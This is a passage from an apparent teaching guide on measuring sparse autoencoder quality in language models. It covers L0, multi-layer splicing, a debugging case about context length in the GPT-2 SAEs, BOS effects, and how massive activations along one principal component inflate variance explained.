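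By this measure, many public SAEs are too sparse. The Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has an L0 of 80. At the same layer, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the lowest average similarity at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. These figures don't transfer directly to GPT-2 small, whose activations have only 768 dimensions.

The evidence that a low L0 is harmful is stronger than the evidence for any exact best value. In one Gemma layer, the average similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the metric mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. They also suspect that one L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others. Their artificial data is based on the assumption that activations are sums of separate directions, which may not be entirely true of a real model.

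Other results also favor a moderately high L0. McDougall and colleagues found that raising L0 improved reconstruction in Gemma 3 1B without much effect on automated interpretability scores. Gao and colleagues got more mixed results. As L0 rose, simple text patterns explained features less well, but labels became easier to predict from single features. A student group using Gemma Scope 2 should include the SAEs with an L0 target of 150, even if those with 10 active features look easier to interpret.

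### Splicing several SAEs at once

All the losses so far were measured with one SAE spliced in at a time. An explanation of a whole model would need SAEs at many layers, and a commenter on the GPT-2 release asked what would happen with all 12 in place. The single-layer increases in the table add up to about 1.7 nats, which would multiply perplexity by more than five. The commenter thought the true increase could be larger. The release's author had not tried it, but had seen errors from early layers carry into later ones.

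The combined increase can be larger or smaller than the sum. If the loss grows with the square of the error, two errors $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$ that reach the same later layer cost an amount proportional to

$$\|\mathbf{e}_1+\mathbf{e}_2\|^2 = \|\mathbf{e}_1\|^2+\|\mathbf{e}_2\|^2+2\,\mathbf{e}_1\cdot\mathbf{e}_2$$

The last term is positive if the errors point in similar directions and negative if they partly cancel. The second SAE also receives activations that the first has already changed, and it may reconstruct them less well if they are unlike its training data. But if both SAEs lose the same information, the second loses less because the first has already removed some of it.

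Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measure the difference directly. For a set of layers $S$, they define overinteraction as

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta\mathrm{CE}_S - \sum_{\ell\in S}\Delta\mathrm{CE}_{\ell}$$

Splicing SAEs into layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B gave strongly negative values for ordinary SAEs, especially at low L0. Adding up the single-layer results would have greatly exaggerated the combined damage.

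The increase in loss can still be large. When Poduval and colleagues spliced four to seven ordinary SAEs, each with 160 active features, into Gemma 2 9B, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.4 nats. They reduced the increase to 0.7 to 1.1 nats by training each later SAE only on the part of the activation that a linear prediction from the previous selected layer could not explain.

On Pythia, these SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones at every L0, but had a lower spliced loss when $k$ was 160 or 320. However, the comparison isn't quite at equal sparsity, because each later reconstruction builds on the earlier ones. The fourth layer's reconstruction can therefore use four times as many active features as an ordinary SAE's.

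Multi-layer results also depend on what each SAE receives as input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares ways of replacing all of a model's MLPs and distinguishes three procedures. Each replacement can receive clean activations, receive activations that already contain earlier errors, or be the only replacement in the model. The three procedures would give similar results if every replacement reproduced its MLP's computation exactly.

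For ordinary residual-stream SAEs, the test is almost meaningless if each SAE encodes activations from the clean run. Each splice overwrites the whole stream, so the last reconstruction erases the effect of the earlier ones. The loss must then equal the loss from splicing in the last SAE alone, which is a useful check on the code. The test measures how errors build up only if each SAE encodes the activation it receives during the spliced run.

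The effect of SAE error also depends on where in the model the SAE is applied. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which removing the SAE errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Removing them from attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

A class can start with two layers of GPT-2 small. Students can use `run_with_saes` to measure the increase in loss with both SAEs together, then with each one separately on the same tokens. If the combined increase is smaller than the sum of the separate increases, they can check whether the same tokens had large loss increases in both single-layer runs. A strong correlation would suggest that the two SAEs lose some of the same information.

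## Finding out why two measurements disagree

Two researchers can measure the same SAE with working code and get very different results, as happened in 2024 with the GPT-2 small SAEs. In the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a second researcher reported spliced losses up to three nats higher than the published ones. The thread is a good debugging case for a class because it includes the wrong guesses as well as the answer.

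### The dispute over the GPT-2 SAEs

The replicator measured layers 1 and 7 with separate code. The first attempt used different text, and the second used OpenWebText, which the SAEs were trained on.

| | Published | Replication, other text | Replication, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: variance explained | 98% | 92% | 95% |
| Layer 1: L0 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Layer 1: spliced loss | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
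| Layer 7: variance explained | 93% | 82% | 86% |
| Layer 7: L0 | 57 | 65 | 59 |
| Layer 7: spliced loss | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

A loss of 6.45 nats is close to the roughly 7 that a model gets by predicting each token from its frequency alone. But L0 was about right, so the SAEs were probably receiving the right activations.

The replicator first suspected padding. Models can predict padding tokens easily, so if Joseph Bloom, who trained the SAEs, had included them in his losses by mistake, those losses would have been too low. But his data seems to have contained very little padding. The mistake would also have lowered his clean loss, so comparing it with the replicator's is a quick test.

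Bloom thought there was an 80% chance of a simple bug. His candidates, from most to least likely, were the wrong activations, heavily padded text, and a different dataset. These SAEs read the residual stream before each block, so it is easy to hook the wrong place. But the replicator had already checked that their activations matched those from TransformerLens. Switching to OpenWebText then improved the reconstruction slightly but made the spliced losses even worse, which ruled out the dataset.

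The decoder bias did not explain the disagreement, although it seemed to at first. Bloom loaded one of the replicator's SAEs into his own code and got bad results, which improved when he added the decoder bias to the input. He concluded that the replicator's code didn't subtract this bias before encoding, but it did. The correction also helped only some of the replicator's other residual-stream SAEs, and it should have helped all of them if the bias were the cause.

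Another researcher, Logan Riggs, found the cause. He had loaded Bloom's SAEs and got results close to the published ones, but performance dropped sharply after the first 128 tokens of a text. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on 128-token sequences, while the replicator had measured the spliced loss on texts of any length. After limiting the texts to 128 tokens, the replicator reproduced Bloom's results.

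Both spliced losses were therefore correct for the text they were measured on. Splicing the original activations back in would not have revealed the difference, because that control should pass at any text length. The replicator suggested reporting the loss increase at the training length and on longer text, since people who used these SAEs on ordinary documents would soon have problems.

### Why the GPT-2 SAEs fail on longer text

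On 1,024-token sequences, the error, L0 and loss increase of these SAEs are reasonable up to about position 128 and then rise steeply. Layers 1 to 4 are the worst affected, while some later layers stay reasonable until about position 200.

An average over long sequences consists mostly of these bad positions. If the loss increase were 0.03 nats for the first 128 tokens and 4 nats after that, the average over 1,024 tokens would be

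$$\frac{128 \times 0.03 + 896 \times 4}{1024} = 3.5 \text{ nats}$$

Students can check whether different context lengths explain the disagreement with one run on long sequences. In these models, a token's loss doesn't depend on the text after it, because attention uses only the current and earlier tokens. Students can therefore record the average loss increase at each position, then average over the first n positions to get the result for a context of length n.

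The failure is probably due to how GPT-2 represents position. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds the matching one to each token's embedding at the start of the residual stream. An SAE trained on 128-token sequences never receives the vectors for later positions, so it can't learn features for them.

Pythia models use rotary position embeddings instead. Before attention compares two vectors, it rotates each by an angle that depends on its token's position, so attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. This adds nothing position-specific directly to the residual stream, so an activation at position 500 can look much like one at position 100. The replicator's SAE for Pythia-70M, also trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, did not break down on longer text.

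That comparison isn't conclusive, because the replicator had also trained on sequences of varying length, left-padding the shorter ones. Another commenter thought the GPT-2 failure required both learned position embeddings and short training sequences.

The explanation is most convincing at layer 0, where the activation is just the token embedding plus the position vector. Activations at later layers are about ten times larger, so the position vector is only a small part of what those SAEs have to reconstruct. They may be failing partly because the model computes something different when it has more text.

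Students can separate the two explanations by giving a 128-token text the position vectors of a much later stretch:

```
far = torch.cat([model.W_pos[:1], model.W_pos[501:628]])
shift = ("hook_pos_embed", lambda pos, hook: far.expand_as(pos))
```

The first token keeps its own vector because GPT-2 treats that position specially. The hook has to be active in both the clean and spliced runs because the shift may also affect the model's own predictions. If the loss increase becomes much larger, the unfamiliar position vectors are enough to cause the failure. If it barely changes, the longer context is the more likely cause.

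### Context length in other models

Context length has a much smaller effect in some models with rotary position embeddings. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024-token sequences. On 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens, reconstruction error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. A student who sees a change of this size on long text has probably not made a mistake.

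Testing on short sequences can also make an SAE's reconstruction error look slightly too low. When Google measured the error by position in Gemma 2 9B, it started near zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For residual-stream SAEs, it then rose slowly before leveling off. A student who tests on 128-token sequences should therefore expect slightly lower error than in Google's 1,024-token figures.

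Sequence length can change FVU even when the SAE isn't getting worse. Delisle and Tan tested one public SAE for Pythia-160M at several lengths. Its FVU was 0.024 on 128-token sequences, 0.063 on 512-token sequences and 0.119 on 2,049-token sequences. Leaving out the first position of each 128-token sequence raised FVU from 0.024 to 0.040. Most of the difference between lengths comes from a few very large activations, which the SAE reconstructs well and which contribute more of the variance in short sequences. Two students could therefore get FVUs that differ by a factor of about five on the same SAE without either having a bug.

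### Smaller errors in the same thread

The thread also turned up several errors that had little to do with the main disagreement.

Bloom's code computed the variance without subtracting the mean activation. He agreed that this was a mistake, but correcting it barely changed his figures, so it did not explain the gap. Students who find a bug should rerun the measurement before assuming it is the cause. The formula for explained variance in *Llama Scope* also leaves out the mean, dividing the squared error by the squared length of the activation.

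The replicator asked for the squared errors, which Bloom had put in a separate training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*. Both researchers had averaged over coordinates instead of summing, which made the errors too small by a factor of 768 for the GPT-2 SAEs and 512 for the replicator's Pythia SAEs. For example, the replicator's error of 0.81 at layer 7 of GPT-2 should be about 620 per token. Bloom's code had also divided each squared error by a measure of the activation's size.

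Doubling all the activations and reconstructions shows which convention a function uses. The result quadruples if the function computes a plain squared error, doubles if it divides that error by the activation's norm, and stays the same if it divides by the variance.

The training report also includes a loss recovered score. A student who compared that score with a plain loss increase would mistake a difference between metrics for a disagreement between measurements.

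**Dead features.** A dead feature is one that never activates. The replicator found that only 46% of the layer 1 features were active on OpenWebText, compared with the published 83%, but had counted them on just 8,192 tokens. If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ independent tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-pN}$$

A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 8,192 tokens. For a feature active on one token in 100,000, the chance is only 8%, and reaching 95% takes about 300,000 tokens. Many features in these SAEs are about this rare. With real text, even more tokens are needed, because a rare feature tends to be active many times in one document and nowhere else.

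**Small batches.** Bloom first suspected that the results disagreed because his own figures came from a small final batch. He recalculated the losses on more batches, but they were still far from the replicator's values. Noise could plausibly explain differences of a few hundredths of a nat, but it was unlikely to explain a gap of three nats.

**Token counts.** Delisle and Tan found that their original code counted active features over 106,496 tokens but divided by 100,000, which made L0 6.5% too high. For a TopK SAE with $k = 64$, this error can give an impossible L0 of 68. A measured L0 above $k$ always means that the count is wrong or that the code is not applying TopK correctly.

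### The beginning-of-sequence token

Many tokenizers put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. Wu's notebook includes this token when it runs a question about wormholes through Gemma 2 2B and counts the active features in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20. The SAE has 7,017 active features on BOS, or 43% of its dictionary, and between 47 and 93 on each of the other 13 tokens.

The 13 ordinary tokens have 937 active features in total, so their average is

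$$\frac{937}{13} = 72$$

This is close to the 71 in the SAE's file name. With BOS included, the average is

$$\frac{937 + 7017}{14} = 568$$

One token has made L0 almost eight times too high. The error shrinks as the sequence gets longer. If ordinary tokens still average 72, L0 for a sequence of $T$ tokens is about $72 + 6945/T$:

| Sequence length | L0 without BOS | L0 with BOS |
|---|---|---|
| 14 tokens | 72 | 568 |
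| 128 tokens | 72 | 126 |
| 1,024 tokens | 72 | 79 |

The 128-token case is the most likely to mislead because 126 is a believable L0. A student could easily conclude that the SAE is less sparse than its label suggests. The notebook also counts only feature values above 1, so a student who counts every nonzero value may get slightly higher numbers.

BOS causes this problem because its activation is unusually large and the SAE never trained on it. Google excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from the training activations. A JumpReLU SAE does not limit how many features can be active, so a large unfamiliar activation can push thousands of scores above their thresholds.

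A TopK SAE can't have this symptom, but its FVU may still reveal the problem. The training data for Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, excluded extremely large activations. When Delisle and Tan tested one of these SAEs on every token, its FVU was 1.02. Leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, about one per 128-token sequence, lowered it to 0.24.

If the SAE's training excluded BOS, students should also measure the spliced loss twice, once with the BOS activation replaced by its reconstruction and once with it unchanged. A large difference means much of the loss increase comes from a token the SAE wasn't trained to reconstruct.

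### Input scaling, the chat model, precision and reused text

**Input scaling.** Developers often rescale activations before training an SAE. Google, *Llama Scope* and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) then adjusted the SAE's weights so that users can feed it ordinary activations. Other SAEs still expect rescaled input, even for the same language model. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 center and normalize each token's activation before encoding it. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) trained another set of GPT-2 SAEs on 256-token sequences, with activations scaled to a length of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7.

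If a student feeds in activation vectors that are three times too long, most feature scores grow too, and more of them usually exceed their thresholds. The main symptoms are a high FVU and, for ReLU or JumpReLU SAEs, an L0 that is far too high. The student can usually confirm or rule out this cause by printing the average length of the input vectors and comparing it with the documented value.

Loading the chat version of a model by mistake, instead of the base version, seems to make only a slight difference to how much the loss rises when an SAE is spliced in. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) spliced a Gemma Scope SAE into both versions of Gemma 2 2B and ran them on 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText. The loss rose by 0.863 nats in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model.

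Both figures are about eight times the 0.11 nats that Neuronpedia lists for the layer 12 SAE of the base model. The difference might come from using a different layer or L0, or from replacing the BOS activation. Whatever the cause, it affects the figures much more than the choice between the base and chat models does.

A comparison between two models is harder to interpret if the text also changes. In *Llama Scope*, one SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.162 nats but the chat model's by 0.090. The chat model was running on chat data, and the paper attributes the smaller increase to chat tasks being less sensitive to SAE error. FVU may also change differently from the loss. Google found that, on chat responses, SAEs trained on the base model did nearly as well as chat-trained ones by loss increase, but less well by FVU.

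Google found a negligible difference between 32-bit and bfloat16 weights when measuring the loss increase against L0. A difference in precision could therefore reasonably explain a gap of one or two hundredths of a nat, but not a much larger one, unless the code also keeps its running totals in low precision.

**Reused training text.** When a commenter asked Bloom about separate training and test sets, he replied that he always evaluated on new prompts but wasn't worried about overfitting, because he had trained on only part of OpenWebText and never repeated an activation. Overfitting is a greater risk when a student trains an SAE on many passes through a small file.

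### A diagnostic table

Before using the table, both sides should run the same 10 sequences and compare token IDs, clean losses and activations, in that order. The first mismatch narrows down the cause. If all three agree, the difference must come from the SAE, the splice or the way the code averages the results.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss increase is far too large on long texts | Text is longer than the SAE's training sequences | Average the loss increase separately at each position |
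| L0 is too high, especially on short prompts | BOS is included | Print L0 for each token, then leave out BOS |
| FVU is near or above 1 | Wrong layer or hook site | Measure FVU at every layer's hook points and look for the lowest |
| FVU is bad at the correct hook site | Decoder bias or input scaling | Compare with the library's own `encode` and `decode`, and print the average input length |
| Clean and spliced losses are both too low | Padding is included | Count the scored tokens and print the ones with the lowest loss |
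| Variance explained is too high | Mean not subtracted | Add a constant vector to activations and reconstructions; FVU should not change |
| Squared error is hundreds of times too small | Averaged over coordinates | Multiply by the activation width |
| L0 is above $k$ in a TopK SAE | Wrong token count, or TopK not applied | Count the active features on one sequence by hand |
| Too many features look dead | Too few tokens | Double the sample and see whether the number falls |
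| Result changes between runs | Small or different samples | Fix the documents and compute an interval |
| Losses differ by 0.02 nats or less | Number precision | Repeat in 32-bit precision |
| FVU is worse than published but the loss increase is similar | Chat model loaded instead of base | Run both models on the same text |
| Results are better than on new documents | Reused training text | Compare training text with unseen text from the same source |

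## Checking whether one direction hides the error

An SAE can explain more than 99% of the variance and still lose much of the variation among ordinary tokens. This happens when a few tokens have such large activations that most of the variance lies along a single direction. Any SAE that reproduces that direction gets a high score, even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Students can check for this with a few extra lines of code.

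### Massive activations and the first principal component

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take extremely large values at a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They use "activation" for a single number, not a whole vector, and loosely define a massive one as larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. The values appear in the same few coordinates whatever the text. In GPT-2, they appear only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, they also appear at the first period or newline, and in some other models they appear at words such as "and" and "of".

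The middle layers, where people often train SAEs, are the most affected. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the values through several models. One or two early layers write them into the residual stream, where they stay until late layers cancel them by adding nearly opposite values. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the fourth and fifth of 28 layers write the values, and the last two cancel them.

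Tokens with massive activations usually become attention sinks, meaning that other tokens direct much of their attention to them. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) explains that a sink passes on very little, so an attention head that focuses on it does almost nothing.

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which activations vary most about their mean. If a share $p$ of tokens lies a distance $D$ from the rest along one direction, the variance along that direction is about $p(1-p)D^2$. In an example with rounded numbers similar to GPT-2's, 1.4% of tokens lie 3,000 units from the rest, and the remaining variance is 4,000. The variance along that direction is then $0.014 \times 0.986 \times 3{,}000^2$, or about 124,000, which is 97% of the total.

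Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a similar result for activations without the mean subtracted. To test the cause in Llama 3 8B, they removed the first layer's MLP output at the start token. That token's activation then stayed about the same length as the other tokens' activations, and the activations no longer collapsed onto one direction.

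### How a small error becomes a large one

Delisle and Tan measured the effect in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on middle-layer activations from 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

FVU splits exactly into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. The two parts of each error vector are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up, and the same is true of each activation's distance from the mean. Let $E_1$ and $V_1$ be the mean squared error and the variance along PC1, and $E_\perp$ and $V_\perp$ the same quantities for everything else. If $w = V_1/(V_1+V_\perp)$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

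$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{E_1+E_\perp}{V_1+V_\perp} = w\,\frac{E_1}{V_1} + (1-w)\,\frac{E_\perp}{V_\perp} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_1 + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_\perp$$

In these SAEs, the error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total squared error. Without that term,

$$\mathrm{FVU}_\perp \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

For GPT-2, $w$ is 0.9685 and the total FVU is 0.00443, so the SAE explains 99.6% of the variance. Dividing the FVU by $1 - w = 0.0315$ gives 0.141, so the SAE misses 14% of the variance outside PC1. For Qwen 2.5 7B, $w$ is 0.99888 and the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance, but $0.00037/0.00112$ is 0.33, so it misses a third of the variance outside PC1.

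| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 98.97% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% |
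| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

Of the nine SAEs, the Qwen SAE explains the largest share of the variance and the Gemma 2 9B SAE explains the smallest. Outside PC1, the Qwen SAE explains the smallest share. Comparisons between SAEs at the same layer of one model are safer because $w$ is the same for all of them, so the two scores usually give the same ranking.

### Running the check

The division is a good way to reinterpret a published score, but the result is sensitive to rounding in $w$. Using 0.97 for GPT-2's $w$ gives 14.8% instead of 14.1%, and using 0.999 for Qwen's gives 37% instead of 33%. Students with access to the activations should measure the two parts directly.

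They should find PC1 on the SAE's training activations or, for a released SAE, on a separate sample of similar text. Delisle and Tan used 50,000 activations. The code below adds three totals to the earlier measurement loop:

```
# Before the loop: find PC1 on separate text, in 64-bit precision
A  = sample of 50,000 activations
A  = A - A.mean(0)
v1 = eigh(A.T @ A).eigenvectors[:, -1]   # largest eigenvalue is last
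p_sum = p_sq = err1 = 0

# Inside the loop, on held-out text
p = x @ v1                    # position along PC1
r = (x - xhat) @ v1           # error along PC1
p_sum += sum(p)
p_sq  += sum(p**2)
err1  += sum(r**2)

# After the loop: variance and mse as before
var1     = p_sq / N - (p_sum / N)**2
mse1     = err1 / N
w        = var1 / variance
fvu_pc1  = mse1 / var1
fvu_rest = (mse - mse1) / (variance - var1)
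```

The four made-up activations from the discussion of FVU formulas, $(10, 0)$, $(-10, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, make a good test. PC1 is the horizontal axis and $w$ is 0.99. When the reconstructions are too short, `fvu_pc1` should be 0.04 and `fvu_rest` should be 0.5. When the errors are at right angles to the activations, the values should be 0.005 and 4. The total FVU is 4.5% in both cases, even though the first SAE loses half of the variance outside PC1 and the second does far worse there than predicting the mean.

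Students can check `v1` by repeating the calculation with a random unit vector, which should give a much smaller `w` if one direction dominates. Checking that the two parts combine to give the total FVU will not reveal a wrong `v1`, because the formula holds for any unit vector. Students should report both FVUs along with `w`.

### When dropping the first token is enough

If only the first token has massive activations, leaving it out of the averages solves the problem. Delisle and Tan found PC1 again after excluding different tokens from sequences of up to 128 tokens:

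| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with BOS | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, with BOS | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first token is enough for GPT-2, so a class that already excludes the start-of-text (BOS) token needs almost no correction. It is also enough for Llama 3.1 8B, but only if the text begins with BOS. Without BOS, other tokens seem to take over its role.

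In Qwen, dropping the first token of each sequence barely changes PC1's share of the variance. About 1.9% of tokens had extremely long activations, but only about 1.3% of tokens came first in their sequence. The other 0.6% are enough to dominate the variance. Some of them are probably periods and newlines, where Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found massive activations.

Padding probably causes the Gemma result. If the tokenizer pads on the left, position zero often holds padding and BOS comes later, so excluding BOS by its token ID is safer than excluding it by its position.

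Another pattern affects every token, so excluding a few can't remove it. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes "residual sinks", coordinates that stay large across all tokens even in models without massive activations. Subtracting the mean removes the constant part of these coordinates, but any remaining variation still counts toward the variance. The simplest rule is to recompute PC1 after excluding the tokens. If it still holds a large share of the variance, students need to compute the FVU outside PC1.

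The FVU outside PC1 also varies less with sequence length. For the public Pythia-160M SAE whose total FVU rose about fivefold on longer sequences, the FVU outside PC1 stayed between 0.18 and 0.20. The longer sequences mainly reduced PC1's share of the variance, from 88% to 33%.

### Training an SAE without the direction

Delisle and Tan propose a correction called bypass. They remove the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the original component back to the SAE's output. The model therefore still receives the direction it uses for attention sinks.

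Bypass reduced the FVU outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other eight models. It also reduced the loss increase in all nine:

| Model | Clean loss | Loss increase, standard SAE | Loss increase, bypass | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
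| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

The smaller reductions are less certain because this table uses only one training run of each SAE. In a separate test with three runs, bypass left GPT-2's spliced loss unchanged at 4.114 but still clearly reduced Qwen's, from 2.505 to 2.462.

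Bypass also has a small advantage in the comparison because it stores one PC1 value per token in addition to the 64 features. When Delisle and Tan reduced the SAE to 63 features to make the totals equal, Qwen kept 99.4% of its improvement in FVU outside PC1. GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B kept between 68% and 80%.

The improvement probably comes from freeing up features. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of a standard SAE's 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none to represent anything else about those tokens.

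The SAE uses so many features because there are countless ways to build one direction from several of them. Suppose the activation is $(6, 0)$ and PC1 is the horizontal axis. A single feature with direction $(1, 0)$ and value 6 reproduces it exactly, but so do two features with directions $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $(0.6,\ -0.8)$, each with value 5. TopK training doesn't favor either solution as long as both fit within the limit of $k$ features. An L1 penalty favors the single feature, because its value of 6 is less than the other solution's total of 10.

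Splitting the direction also distorts rankings of features by importance. Removing the first of the two features leaves $(3, -4)$, which is wrong both along PC1 and outside it, because the vertical parts no longer cancel. These features therefore look very important, although another training run may use completely different ones. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. Only 5.5% of the top 50 had a close match in another run, compared with 47% of all features. Bypass raised the top-50 figure to 73%. Students who rank features in a released SAE can get a similar benefit without retraining by excluding those with a squared cosine similarity to PC1 of 0.01 or more.

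### What the check finds in released SAEs

The problem also affects Gemma Scope 2, the release recommended for longer projects. Delisle and Tan tested 12 of its SAEs, all for Gemma 3 1B, and found that the FVU outside PC1 was typically about 2.1 times the total FVU. This implies that PC1 holds about half the variance, even with BOS excluded. McDougall and colleagues divided all the activations at a site by one fixed number before training, which changes their scale but not PC1's share of the variance.

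These results change the comparison between layers. For SAEs with about 16,000 features and an L0 of about 60, the scores were:

| Layer of Gemma 3 1B | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.1% | 13.0% |
| 13 | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| 22 | 20.0% | 27.3% |

The reconstruction at layer 22 is much worse than the one at layer 13 by total FVU, but the two are equally good outside PC1. A student who compared only the total FVUs could easily spend the rest of a project trying to explain a difference that comes from PC1's share of the variance.

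The effect is much smaller in most of the SAEs tested from the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 release, with typical ratios of 1.02 to 1.05. Middle layers can be exceptions. For the Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of about 80, FVU was 21% overall and 26% outside PC1. OpenAI's low ratio depends on the units, because its SAEs rescale each token's activation separately. The ratio for the same SAE was 10.9 when measured on the original GPT-2 activations.

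A believable total FVU can hide a complete failure outside PC1. One Qwen Scope SAE at layer 18 had a total FVU of 0.23 on all tokens but an FVU of 20.8 outside PC1. Without the activations with extremely large norms, which its training had also left out, the total FVU was 0.33 and the FVU outside PC1 was 0.34.

### Should the direction count as explained?

One argument for counting PC1 is that the model depends on it. When Delisle and Tan set every activation's position along PC1 to the overall average, Qwen's loss rose by almost 6 nats. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly found that removing attention sinks completely makes models worse, although weakening them moderately can help. On this argument, the total FVU correctly penalizes an SAE that fails to reproduce PC1.

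The first principal component (PC1), however, often contains almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model stopped working. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity at 5.47, so the values were acting as a constant stored in the model's activations. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to recognize the sentiment, topic or emotion of a text. With only PC1 from GPT-2 as input, accuracy was 38%, roughly what guessing would give. It was 80% with the full activation, and removing PC1 made no difference.

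How constant PC1 is depends on the model. Delisle and Tan compared the overall average with a separate average for each token position:

| Model | Clean loss | PC1 set to its overall average | PC1 set to its average at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

Replacing the PC1 component with a fixed value for each position raises the loss only slightly in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen it raises the loss by 1.9 nats, probably because some massive activations occur at different positions in different texts. PC1 therefore carries some information about which tokens are sinks.

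Massive activations also seem to be a side effect of model design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalization step, which reduced its largest values from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved its perplexity. An SAE for that model might well explain less variance without representing the text any worse.

Counting PC1 as explained is reasonable, but it is only one direction out of hundreds or thousands. The total FVU measures how close the reconstructed vectors are to the originals, while the FVU outside PC1 is better evidence of how much text-dependent information the SAE has kept. PC1's large variance doesn't distort the loss increase in the same way, because the loss increase doesn't weight errors by variance. Loss recovered can still be inflated, because ablating the residual stream also removes PC1, and restoring it raises the SAE's score.

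## Investigating what the unexplained part contains

Once a group trusts its measurements, it can study the SAE error itself, which is a vector for each token. Students can compare these vectors with random ones, try to predict them, look for the tokens where they do the most damage, or reduce some of that damage through training. All of these projects reuse the splice code.

### Comparing the error with random vectors

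Any change to an activation as large as the SAE error would do some damage, so a random vector of the same length is a natural control. Wes Gurnee ran this control, mentioned earlier, on the GPT-2 small SAEs in 2024, using about 2 million tokens. KL was 2.2 to 4.5 times higher with the SAE's reconstructions than with the random vectors, depending on the layer.

Gurnee found that neither shrinkage nor a few extreme tokens explained the gap. The gap also remained when he replaced the activation of only a single token, so errors building up across the text could not fully explain it. He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing squared error further might not make them more faithful to the model.

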